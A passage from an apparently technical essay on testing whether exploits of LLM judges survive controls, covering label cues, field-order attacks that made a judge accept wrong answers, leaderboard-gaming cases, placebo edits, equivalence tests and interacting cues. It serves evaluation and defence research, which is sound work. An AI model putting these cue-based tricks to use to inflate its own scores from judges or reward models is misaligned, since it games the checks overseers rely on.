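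The prompt may partly explain why the judge didn't mention the label. It asked the judge to explain briefly why the chosen response was better, and for the explanations it told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, so the judge had little reason to bring up a date. Mentioning a label also doesn't necessarily show that it influenced the judge, since a judge could mention it to dismiss it. A different prompt might therefore produce more mentions without making them more reliable.

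Swapping labels can also change a judge's explanation without changing its verdict. For cases where the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal measured whether the explanation had moved towards the language of the labels. About 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama's had, compared with 10% or fewer for the other three judges. Placebo badges had a similar effect on Mistral and Llama. Tapwal also reports that explanations for unchanged verdicts differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. That seems too high, because under Tapwal's formula it would mean that the two explanations' numerical representations pointed in broadly opposite directions.

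The cue can thus influence a judge's explanation as well as its verdict, so the explanation can't replace the test. The voters' stated reasons on the French arena couldn't replace it either.

### Labels that name the judge or its rivals

Researchers often say that judges favour their own writing, but the writing's style or quality could explain that preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in prose style by having each of ten models pick 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. For each judge, the researchers paired its own selections with others it had scored about equally without labels. They then presented every selection both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model".

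The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points, while the true source changed it by only 0.02. The label had almost the same effect whether or not it was true.

The researchers also had unlabelled scores, so they could separate rewards for the "own" label from penalties for the other. Claude Opus 4.7 gave 0.28 points more under the "own" label and barely changed its scores under the other. GPT-5.5 kept its scores the same under the "own" label and took off 0.34 points under the other. Six of the ten judges both raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other. But the second label also explicitly attributed the selection to a language model, which the first did not, so some of the penalty may be for AI authorship in general.

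Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. The overall score rose by 0.20, so a test that used only that score would not have shown the drop in feasibility.

Averaging over documents can also hide reversals. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename. One filename was neutral, and the others named a person or an AI model as the source. Each judge scored each version 152 times. On average, Claude scored a document 0.10 points lower when the filename named Claude than when it named a rival. But it scored one document 0.75 points higher under the Claude label than under a rival's, and another 0.56 points lower.

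The first experiment used only four documents, but a second with 90 AI-written texts confirmed the result. The part of the label effect that was consistent across texts made up about 63% of the variance for GPT and Gemini, but only 18% for Claude. So, especially for Claude, an average effect near zero is poor evidence that a label did not affect a given answer's score.

### The way the request reaches the judge

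A cue can also work when the request is presented one way and fail when it is presented another way. In *Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges*, Liu (2026) studied Jev, a service that picks a verdict from a fixed list. Jev compared a reply's final answer with a trusted reference answer. In the main test, all 200 replies had a wrong final answer. Liu then made a tiny edit that left the wrong answer in place, so the right verdict was still "incorrect".

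The request contained the question, the reference and the reply as separate fields. Liu sent it with the fields either in the order in which the program had inserted them or in alphabetical order, with the same content. These are the numbers of wrong answers that Jev accepted:

| Order of the fields | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| As inserted | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Alphabetical | 2 of 200 | 52 of 200 |

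In the alphabetical order, the edit raised false acceptance from 1% to 26%. The effect of presentation on the attack is the difference between the two gains:

(26% − 1%) − (0% − 0%) = 25 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from 19 to 31 points, and the figure was 23.5 points with a second set of grading instructions. Jev passed basic checks on right and wrong answers in both orders, so ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't have revealed the problem. GPT-6 Sol, tested the same way, accepted none of the wrong answers, though a few responses were missing.

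Liu had earlier found no effect on 200 other questions, using only the inserted order. A follow-up on 28 old questions suggested that the order mattered. Because the experiment above then tested this on new questions, Liu is unlikely to have picked out a chance pattern. The cause is still unknown, because alphabetical sorting moved several parts of the request at once.

The order of the fields isn't part of the answer, so an attacker who controls only the answer can't change it. But a tester who removes a cue from a request arranged differently may be testing an attack that doesn't work there. The results of label tests can also depend on the request's format. In a small exploratory check with one document and one model, Popov found that a filename naming Claude raised Claude's mark by 0.69 points when the text and filename were in the prompt. In another set-up with the text in the prompt,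 the filename made no difference, and when the document was an uploaded file, it lowered the mark by 0.28 points. The tester should send both versions in the exact format the judge receives in use.

### From labels to tone and structure

A label gives the judge information it usually can't check, such as the author's education. The judge may respond quite differently to tone and structure, which it has to detect in the text itself.

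Models from all three companies wrote the texts in Popov's second experiment, so the effect of the label can be compared with the effect of who wrote the text. Under a neutral filename, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than its usual severity and the writers' general quality would predict. Gemini scored its family's 0.55 higher, and Claude scored its family's 0.28 lower. Naming the judge's own family instead of a rival in the filename added 0.02 points for GPT and 0.16 for Gemini, and had no clear effect for Claude. A label test would therefore have greatly understated how differently these judges treat their own families' writing. It still isn't clear what in the writing they respond to.

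The results from Chae and colleagues suggest the opposite. A simple classifier could identify each model from its choice of story ingredients 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Yet without labels, the judges showed no overall preference for their own selections after the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's severity, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Here the label had an effect that the models' own traces didn't. But choosing ingredients is different from writing in a particular style, and Chae and colleagues say that nobody has examined whether stylistic traces affect judges the way explicit labels do.

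None of these studies tested a label about the author's confidence, but Tapwal made the wording of some summaries more assertive. With the ordinary prompt, this moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the assertive summary. Showing the "true" labels moved 29% to 49%, so the size of a label's effect poorly predicts the effect of tone.

The ranking of different prompts did carry over. Asking the judges to work through a list of criteria made them more susceptible to labels, assertive wording and padding. Making them quote evidence and finalize their notes before scoring nearly eliminated all three effects. Under that procedure, the judges called most pairs a tie. This was reasonable for these summaries, since two human annotators called 94 and 92 of 100 pairs ties. It is less clear how well the procedure would work on answers that differ in quality.

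To find out whether a judge rewards confident wording or merely a label that describes the author as confident, a tester could have it score a confident and a cautious version of the same answer, each with a "confident author" label and with a "cautious author" label. Comparing the labels on one version would be as clean as the tests above. Comparing the two versions under one label would diagnose an attack that works through tone, but it requires a careful rewrite and a placebo edit.

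## What follows when the exploit survives the control, or vanishes?

Each of these tests measures an attack's gain before and after a control. The attack may still exploit the suspected cue even if the gain survives, and something else may explain the gain even if it vanishes.

### When the gain survives

Two published attacks survived the controls that leaderboards use. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an uninformative constant answer had a raw win rate of 59.5% on AlpacaEval, and that length control raised the rate to 76.8% because the answer was short. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control left the gain from meaning-preserving style edits nearly unchanged.

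A preference for long answers can't explain why a short one won. Length control usually favours short answers, so the rise to 76.8% doesn't mean that the exploit was stronger than it first looked. Because the tested answer never changed, the regression could estimate the length coefficient only from whether that answer won more often when the baseline's answer was shorter. This is weak evidence of how the judge would have treated a longer version of the constant answer.

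Yang and colleagues conclude that their edits exploit subtler biases than style control can measure. That is plausible, but a gain can survive a control for several reasons:

| Why the gain may survive | Further test |
|---|---|
| The judge rewards a different cue | Remove the other candidates one at a time, each with its own placebo edit |
| The measured feature is too coarse a stand-in for the cue | Measure the cue more finely, or edit it directly |
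| The regression has the wrong form | Fit a more flexible curve, or compare only answers that are nearly equal in the cue |
| Another cue is enough by itself | Remove both cues at once |
| The edited answer really is better | Have people compare it with the original without knowing which is which |

When the gain survives a statistical control, the cue may have been measured too coarsely or the regression may have the wrong form. Cue ablation needs neither a measurement nor a regression, so it is a sensible next step. If ablation removes the gain and a placebo edit doesn't, the tester probably suspected the right cue and the regression failed to adjust for it.

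The regression's form can greatly affect how much of an attack's gain survives the control. Suppose a judge gives one extra point to any answer over 300 words and otherwise ignores length. An attack that lengthens answers from 280 to 320 words gains the whole point. But a straight line fitted to this judge's scores, for answers spread evenly between 100 and 1,000 words, spreads the extra point over the whole range. It attributes only about 0.05 points to those 40 words, so about 0.95 points remain after the control, even though the gain is entirely due to length.

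Yang and colleagues also tried a non-linear version of style control and reached the same conclusion, so the linear form of the standard control is probably not why their gain survived. But neither version can adjust for a feature that isn't in the regression.

Their results make it harder to rule out that some edited answers were better. A language model rated most of them over 90% similar in meaning to the originals, but an edit can make an answer clearer without changing its meaning, and the clearer answer would then deserve part of its higher score.

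### Do judges prefer English, or text they find familiar?

It can be hard to tell whether a suspected cue is wrong or just badly measured. A harmless example is the preference of many language-model judges for answers in English over answers in other languages. Earlier research had found that judges favour text with low perplexity, which is text a language model can easily predict. If English answers have lower perplexity, the preference for English might only be a preference for predictable text.

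Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested this by fitting two regressions to the judges' preferences:

preference = α₀ + α₁ · (difference in perplexity)

preference = β₀ + β₁ · (difference in perplexity) + γ_language

Zhou and colleagues conclude that familiarity, measured by perplexity, can't fully explain the preference for English. Perplexity was only weakly related to the verdicts, with a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 for one judge built for multilingual use. At the same difference in perplexity, that judge was more inclined to choose an English answer when the other was in Chinese than when both were in English. If familiarity explained the whole preference, the other answer's language would have made no difference in that comparison.

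This is good evidence against perplexity as the only cue, but weaker evidence against familiarity. Perplexity depends partly on how a model splits text into tokens, which differs between English and Chinese, so two answers with equal perplexity may not be equally familiar to the judge. Adding language as a predictor could then improve the fit because it helps measure familiarity.

The effect of a poor measure is easy to estimate if its errors are random. Let r be the share of the variation in the measured feature, among answers of the same kind, that reflects the real cue. Then

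gain left after the control ≈ (1 − r) × gain due to the cue

Suppose a 2-point gain comes entirely from a confident tone, and the tone classifier has an r of 0.6. The control removes 1.2 points and leaves 0.8, which someone might wrongly attribute to another cue.

Comparing answers with similar values of the cue avoids choosing a curve, but it can leave too few cases in some groups. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether judges favour their own outputs because they find them familiar. It sorts all the outputs into four groups by how predictable each judge found them. In the most predictable group, the self-preference ratio, which is above 1 when judges favour their own outputs, was still 1.48 on a programming benchmark but only 1.03 on a health benchmark. The other three groups gave unreliable results because the judges' own outputs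 rarely fell into them. Self-recognition, meaning whether the judge recognised an output as its own, separated the cases better, with a ratio of 1.88 for recognised outputs on the programming benchmark. Self-recognition is therefore a better candidate than familiarity, although it could also be correlated with other features of the text.

### When the gain vanishes

Suppose an attacked answer scores 7, the plain one scores 5, and removing the confident tone brings the attacked answer back to 5. The judge may be rewarding confidence, but the edit could also have lowered the score in other ways. It could have damaged the answer, for example by deleting a useful conclusion along with a boast, in which case the judge was right to lower the score. Or it could have removed a second cue, since deleting boasts also shortens an answer, and stripping markdown to test headings also removes bold type.

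To check whether the edit damaged the answer, the tester can compare the edited answer with the attacked one, and can also make the same kind of edit to the plain answer, such as deleting about as many sentences. If the plain answer also loses 2 points, the edit itself probably lowers the score, and the confident tone may have contributed nothing.

To check for a second cue, the tester can restore only the suspected one by rewriting a few of the remaining sentences in a confident tone, without making the answer longer, and then score it again. If the score returns to 7, the shorter length can't have caused the drop. If it stays at 5, the edit must have removed something else that the judge rewards, or damaged the answer.

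The edited answer may also be so unusual that the judge's score for it means very little. Researchers who study which parts of an input a model relies on have long faced this problem.

### Text unlike the judge's training data

Researchers used to test whether certain pixels mattered to an image classifier by blanking them out and measuring how far its accuracy fell. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can be misleading. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in a large collection of photographs with an average colour cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and the first classifier had failed largely because it had never seen such pictures.

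The "remove and retrain" method trains a new model on the altered data before measuring the drop in performance. This takes a lot of compute, since every measurement needs a full training run, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still rates it among the more defensible tests of this kind.

The retrained model is not the one under study, though, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) warns that a conclusion about the retrained model may not hold for the original. This matters for judges because someone diagnosing an attack wants to know why the original judge gave it a high score. A judge retrained on answers without headings might start to reward something else.

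Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, question the original argument for retraining. They say the cause of the drop in a fixed model is clear, because only the input changed, but they see a problem in treating the drop as evidence of what the model has learned. For example, suppose a model is trained to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher tests how much a word matters by replacing it with a placeholder. The model never saw the placeholder in training, so its response depends largely on its random starting values and its designers' choices, and the word's measured importance therefore depends on them too.

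They propose including altered inputs in the original training, so that the model people test is also the one they use. They added a copy of each training text with most of its words removed. This made the models much more robust to missing words and lowered their accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. A team training a new reward model could do the same. This wouldn't help diagnose an attack on an existing judge, because the extra training would produce a different judge.

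Retraining also doesn't guarantee that a large drop in accuracy reflects what the model relies on. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blanked out half of each picture in a set of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one random block, though neither choice used any information about the model. They also blurred or otherwise smoothed the maps of important pixels that explanation methods produce. Smoothing can't add information about the model, but it improved the methods' scores in 150 of 162 comparisons.

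The block result implies that if the ablation deletes a whole paragraph, deleting the same number of words scattered across the answer is a poor placebo, because the two edits do different kinds of damage.

Correcting the model's output takes less computation than retraining the model. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are blanked out and the tumour is still visible. They leave the classifier unchanged and fit a simple correction, Wz + b, to its output scores z, so that its verdicts on altered inputs match its verdicts on the originals as closely as possible. The correction often worked as well as retraining or better. The models they tested included a language model answering medical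 questions.

If the tester applied the correction to a judge and fitted it to answers with the suspected cue removed, the correction would cancel the drop that the test is supposed to measure. Fitting it to placebo-edited answers would be safer.

Edited answers are usually much less strange than photographs with 90% of the pixels missing. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), which has a language model edit out a misleading feature, assumes that the edited texts stay within the range of the training data. This assumption is reasonable when the edit rewords a sentence or two, but less reasonable when the edit shortens an answer to a set length by cutting it off in the middle of an argument.

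For a judge that nobody can retrain, the practical solution is a placebo that makes the text equally unusual. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, used such placebos to study why old and new versions of a judge score the same research proposals differently. They gave both versions the same packet of facts about each proposal, to test whether the difference came from the information available to them. The packets had a small effect, but packets of irrelevant facts had a similar one, so they attribute the effect to format rather than content. They say they would have overclaimed three effects without the placebos.

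### How much of the gain is due to the cue?

The placebo edit also changes the size of the effect. In this invented example, the team suspects that the judge rewards a confident tone, so the placebo rewords the same number of sentences but keeps the tone.

| Version | Average score | Gain over the plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 5.0 | – |
| Attacked answer | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Attacked answer, confident tone removed | 6.5 | 1.5 |
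| Attacked answer, placebo edit | 6.7 | 1.7 |

Without the placebo, the team would say that tone accounts for 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 points, or 25% of the gain. But rewording alone cost 0.3 points, so

share due to the cue = (gain after placebo − gain after removal) / original gain = (1.7 − 1.5) / 2.0 = 10%

Tone accounts for 0.2 points of the attack's gain. It may be a real flaw, but fixing it would leave most of the gain in place, so the team should focus mostly on the 1.5 points that survive the removal. The 0.3 points lost to rewording also need explaining, since the placebo may have made the answer worse or broken up a phrase that raises the judge's score.

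### How many answers does the test need?

An effect of 0.2 points is small compared with the usual variation in scores, so the team needs many answers to detect it. For each question, the team scores the placebo version and the version without the confident tone, then subtracts one score from the other. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error of their average over n questions is 1.0/√n.

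A two-sided test at the 5% level calls the average significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would fall short about half the time. To succeed 80% of the time (80% power), the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.8 in total. Zhang and Yang use the same multiple to report the smallest effects that their tests could reliably detect. Setting 0.2 = 2.8 × 1.0/√n gives

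n = (2.8 × 1.0 / 0.2)² = 14² = 196 pairs

Detecting an effect of 0.2 points requires 196 pairs. With 50 pairs, the test would detect it only about 29% of the time. An effect of 0.1 points would require 784 pairs. The pairs should come from different questions, because scoring 50 answers four times gives 200 differences but averages out only the judge's randomness, not the variation between questions.

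Skipping the placebo makes the test look much easier than it is. If the comparison with the unedited attacked answer has the same standard deviation, about 32 pairs are enough to detect the misleading drop of 0.5 points. A team could run a small test, get a clearly significant result and report that tone explains a quarter of the gain.

Even with 196 pairs, the estimate of the share is imprecise. If the estimate were exactly 0.2 points, its 95% interval would run from 0.06 to 0.34 points. Treating the 2.0-point gain as exact, tone would account for between 3% and 17% of it. We could then reject a share of 25%, but we couldn't tell whether tone is a trivial part of the attack or a sixth of it.

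### When the remaining gain isn't significant

Suppose another team removes a different cue, and the attack's gain falls from 2.0 points to 0.15. With 50 pairs and a standard deviation of 1.0, the 95% interval runs from −0.13 to 0.43. The remaining gain isn't statistically significant, but the team can't conclude that the exploit has vanished, because the data are also compatible with a remaining gain of 0.4 points, a fifth of the original.

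*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* describes this as a common and persistent mistake, because a non-significant result may mean only that the effect was hard to detect with the data available. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, notes that nothing is detectable if the evaluation is small enough. A careless tester could make any exploit seem to vanish by using too few answers.

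An equivalence test can show that the remaining gain is too small to matter, although no test can show that it is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains. The tester chooses a margin, the smallest remaining gain that would matter in practice. In studies of back pain, for example, researchers have used 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, because that is about where patients start to report feeling "slightly better". For a judge, the margin might be the smallest gain that would change a model's place on a leaderboard. The tester should choose it before seeing the results, since a wide enough margin would make almost any remaining gain look negligible.

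The standard procedure, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out for psychologists, consists of two one-sided tests. With a margin of 0.2 points, one tests whether the data rule out a remaining gain of 0.2 or more, and the other whether they rule out a loss of 0.2 or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the tester can treat the gain as practically gone. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. Here are four possible results, again with a standard deviation of 1.0:

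| Pairs | Remaining gain | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.15 | −0.13 to 0.43 | −0.08 to 0.38 | Too few data to tell |
| 400 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | −0.03 to 0.13 | Practically gone |
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.23 | Some gain remains and may matter |
| 2,500 | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.11 | Some gain remains but is too small to matter |

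An ordinary significance test would treat the first two results alike, because neither differs significantly from zero. It would also treat the last two alike, although only one of them is small enough to ignore.

Equivalence tests can need a lot of data. If the true remainder is zero, 80% power with a margin of 0.2 takes about 215 pairs. If the true remainder is 0.1, it takes about 620, because the estimate must be precise enough to tell 0.1 from 0.2. A tester who cares about a remaining gain but not a loss can run just one of the two tests, which takes about 155 pairs when the true remainder is zero. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether a language model can stand in for human annotators, likewise finds that its two-sided version needs substantially more items than its one-sided version.

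An equivalence test can support a claim that an edit left the quality of an answer unchanged. Xu and colleagues report that their rewrites preserved the quality of the answers as people rated it. The lack of a significant difference between the ratings isn't enough to support such a claim. Equivalence tests can also put a limit on how much a cue contributes. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, the effect of the facts' content, as opposed to their format, was −0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.01. That effect was not significant, but their equivalence test was more informative because it ruled out effects of 0.174 standard deviations or more.

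An equivalence test can still mislead if the judge's scores barely distinguish between answers. Zhang and Yang found that one judge, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score, although it wrote specific reasons for each. Few edits change such a judge's scores, so nearly all the paired differences are zero and the equivalence test passes easily. To guard against this, the tester can include an edit that should lower the score, such as replacing a correct conclusion with a wrong one, and check that the score falls. This check has to use the same prompt as the main test, because rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in Mistral's scores.

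## What do these tests miss when several cues interact?

Removing a cue tests only whether it is necessary for the gain. When the answer contains a second cue, the test can miss a cue that the judge rewards or wrongly identify one that has no effect alone. These errors come from the second cue, so a careful placebo and plenty of data don't prevent them.

Take the two imaginary judges from earlier that respond to a pair of cues, with a confident tone now in place of length. Both give a plain answer 5 and an attacked answer, which has headings and a confident tone, 7. One judge gives the extra 2 points for either cue and adds nothing for having both:

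| Either cue is enough | Plain tone | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| No headings | 5 | 7 |
| Headings | 7 | 7 |

The other gives them only when the answer has both cues:

| Both cues are needed | Plain tone | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| No headings | 5 | 5 |
| Headings | 5 | 7 |

Two cues are redundant when either alone is enough to produce the attack's gain, and joint when the judge needs both. If a tester removes redundant cues one at a time, neither appears to matter, although removing both eliminates the gain. If headings and tone are joint cues, removing either one eliminates the gain, so a team that tested only one of them would attribute 100% of the gain to that cue.

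The interaction term measures how much the effect of one cue changes when the other is present:

interaction = J(1,1) − J(1,0) − J(0,1) + J(0,0)

Here J(1,0) is the score with headings and a plain tone, and J(0,1) is the score with a confident tone and no headings. The interaction is 7 − 7 − 7 + 5 = −2 for the redundant cues and 7 − 5 − 5 + 5 = +2 for the joint cues. It is zero when the cues' combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects.

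The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the gain among the cues, can give the same result for redundant cues as for joint ones. It averages what each cue contributes over every possible order of adding them. If headings and a confident tone are redundant, headings add 2 points when they come first and 0 when they come after the tone, so their Shapley value is 1. If the two cues work only jointly, headings add 0 points when they come first and 2 when they come last, which also averages to 1. Tone likewise has a value of 1 in both cases.

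| What the judge rewards | Loss from removing headings | Loss from removing tone | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 and 1 |
| Only both together | 2 | 2 | +2 | 1 and 1 |
| Each cue, 1 point apiece | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 |

"Half the gain is due to headings" therefore fairly describes three judges that need different repairs. If a team stops the judge from responding to headings, the attack loses all of its gain if the cues are joint, half if they are additive and none if they are redundant.

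### Redundant and joint cues in real models

Image classifiers give the clearest example of near-redundancy. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) used composite pictures in which a classifier had to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background matched the type of car 95% of the time, and so did an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. An ordinary classifier was right 97.6% of the time on pictures with the same mixture. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, by 11.2 points when only the object was, and by 69.2 points when both were. The last drop is far larger than the other two combined (26.5 points), so one matching cue was usually enough for the classifier to answer correctly.

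*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports something closer to a joint cue in judges that inspect the record of another AI agent's work. The judges received notes about the verdict. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo note of equal length. When the note made a claim, the source did matter, with a domain expert having the largest effect and an earlier language-model judge the smallest. A tester who added only the expert's name would have concluded that the source has no effect, when it does have one in combination with a claim. The cues aren't fully joint, though, because the claim had a substantial effect whichever source made it.

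Most studies of judges can't show how cues interact because they change one thing at a time. Marioriyad and colleagues tested each kind of label separately, so we can't tell from their results how a judge would treat a text labelled both "expert" and "1950". *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses only pairs where the length ratio between the rejected and the chosen answer is at most 2 when it tests biases other than length. This keeps length from confounding the results, but it also hides any cue that works only in much longer answers. *BiAxisBias* (2026), which examines bias in language models more generally, acknowledges that its main set of 18 conditions can't identify interactions because it varies one factor at a time. A separate check used every combination of four factors, and the largest two-way interaction was between task and sentiment. Its size varied about sixfold between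 models, so an interaction found in one judge may be much weaker in another.

### The answer depends on the scale

Suppose two cues each add 1 to an answer's log-odds of winning, which the logistic function converts to a probability. An answer that would win 50% of the time without either cue wins 73.1% with one and 88.1% with both. The effects add exactly in log-odds, but in win rates the first cue adds 23.1 percentage points and the second adds only 15.0, so the interaction in win rates is 88.1 − 73.1 − 73.1 + 50 = −8.1 points.

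The same judge and cues can give a positive interaction if the opponent is stronger:

| Log-odds with neither cue | Neither cue | One cue | Both cues | Interaction in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | −8.1 points |
| −1 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 0 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | +8.1 points |

A tester who looked only at win rates might call these cues partly redundant against one opponent and partly joint against another. The two judges at the start of this section are more extreme. With one, a second cue adds nothing once the first is present, and with the other, neither cue has any effect alone. No rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order can make the effects additive in either case.

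Win rates also have a ceiling, which can hide differences between cues. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, asked AI shopping agents to choose between two matched products, one of which carried a cue such as a best-seller claim. Six of these cues each won at least 95% of the choices when the prices were equal. The researchers then raised the price of the product with the cue until the agent chose it only half the time. The premium this took ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, so cues with similar win rates differed widely in strength. The ceiling also affects tests that combine cues. If two cues each win 97% of the time, adding one to the other can raise the win rate by at most 3 points, so they would look redundant even if each still had a strong effect. When the researchers later combined cues, they chose ones below the ceiling. Someone testing a judge could avoid the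 ceiling in a similar way, by adding factual errors to the attacked answer until it wins about half the time.

Tests that remove one cue at a time and record only which answer wins can also miss every cue. For example, an attacked answer might have eight cues that each add 1 to its winning margin, and poorer substance that subtracts 3. Its margin is 5, and removing any one cue lowers it to 4, so the answer still wins all eight tests. It stops winning only when the tester has removed five cues.

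In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tested an image classifier trained on pictures with eight artificial cues. Randomising one cue at a time and counting changed verdicts detected none of the cues in three of five training runs, whereas measuring the change in the classifier's margin detected all eight. When an AI judge returns a score or a probability, measuring the change in that value can bring the same improvement and requires nothing extra.

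The choice of formula can also change the measured interaction, so a reported interaction is hard to interpret without both the scale and the formula. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how cues about characteristics such as race and gender affect a model's behaviour. The combined effect of two cues was only about two-thirds of the sum of their separate effects. But a stricter test in the same paper, which uses the four-term formula above, gave an interaction close to zero.

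### What additive regressions get wrong

The Arena's style control adds up one term for each feature and has no term for combinations. To see what this does, suppose someone fits an additive regression to scores from the two imaginary judges, with all four versions of the answer equally common. In both cases the regression gives each cue 1 point, the same as its Shapley value. These are the scores after it subtracts the estimated effects:

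| Answer | Either cue is enough | Both cues are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cue | 5 | 5 |
| One cue | 7 − 1 = 6 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Both cues | 7 − 2 = 5 | 7 − 2 = 5 |

The control works for the full attack but gives the wrong score to answers with only one cue. If the judge accepts either cue, such an answer keeps a point it doesn't deserve, and if the judge needs both, the control subtracts a point the answer never gained. On a leaderboard, a model that uses headings but writes in a plain tone would rank too high or too low, depending on a difference between the judges that the regression can't represent.

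*CyclicJudge* (2026) models scores with terms for the test scenario, the generated answer and the judge, and leaves their interactions in the residual, which it treats as noise. If a judge is lenient on reasoning tasks and strict on creative ones, the method can cancel only its average severity. Similarly, an omitted interaction between two style cues looks like inconsistency in the judge or distorts the other coefficients.

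Adding a term for headings multiplied by tone would fix the invented regression, but only if the data contain enough answers with just one of the cues. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 490 have both cues, 490 have neither, 10 have only the headings, and 10 have only the tone. The estimate of the interaction then has about 13 times the variance it would have with 250 answers of each kind. Similarly, adding an omitted variable to a regression helps remove the bias only when the cues sometimes vary separately.

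### Rewriting twice doesn't cancel an interaction

RATE, which rewrites every answer twice, assumes that accidental changes don't interact with the cue under test. The imaginary judges show how badly this assumption can fail. Suppose a tester uses plain answers to measure the effect of a confident tone, and the rewriter adds headings to everything it rewrites. Both versions that RATE compares will have headings, so it seems the headings should cancel out.

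If either cue is enough to raise the score, the headings already add the extra points, so both versions score 7 and confidence appears to have no effect, even though it added 2 points to the original answers. If the score rises only when both cues are present, the confident version scores 7 and the other scores 5, so confidence appears to add 2 points, even though it would have added nothing to the original answers.

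Even with a perfect rewriter, a smaller problem would remain because RATE reports an average. If the judge adds 2 points only when an answer has both confidence and headings, and 30% of the answers have headings, the average effect of confidence is 0.6 points. The actual effect is 2 points for answers with headings and zero for the rest. Splitting the results by whether the answer has headings would reveal this without further testing, but the tester has to suspect headings first.

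### When a cue matters only in context

Joint cues raise a difficulty for the definition of a flaw, because a combination of features can matter to the right answer as well as to the judge. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate features that are irrelevant from features that matter only in context. They use two probabilities from causal theory, both of which hold the rest of the text fixed:

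probability of necessity = P(the label would change if the feature were replaced | the text has the feature and the label)

probability of sufficiency = P(the label would appear if the feature were added | the text has neither)

In a review that begins "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", replacing Spielberg with any other director would leave the review positive. The name is neither necessary nor sufficient for the positive label, so a model should ignore it. Many of the experiments use natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In this task, the word "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency. If the first sentence describes a sum that grows over time and the second says it "will not grow", nobody could tell that the pair is a contradiction without knowing whether "not" is there. But adding "not" to an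 arbitrary sentence doesn't usually create a contradiction.

With a judge's score of 7 as the label, these probabilities distinguish redundant cues from joint ones, which Shapley values can't do. Suppose headings and a confident tone nearly always occur together. If the cues are redundant, the sufficiency of headings is 1, because adding them to any low-scoring answer raises it to 7. Their necessity is near 0, because most answers with headings also have the confident tone, which keeps the score at 7 when the headings are removed. If the cues are joint, the necessity of headings is 1 and their sufficiency is near 0.

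Joshi and colleagues use the correct label, whereas a test of an attack uses the judge's verdict. Both are worth measuring, because headings may help readers navigate a long answer but clutter a short one. A judge that rewards headings only in long answers would then show a positive interaction between headings and length without having a flaw. To check this, the tester would need to have people rate the same four versions as the judge, then compare the interaction in their ratings with the one in the judge's verdicts.

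### What happened when researchers removed contextual features

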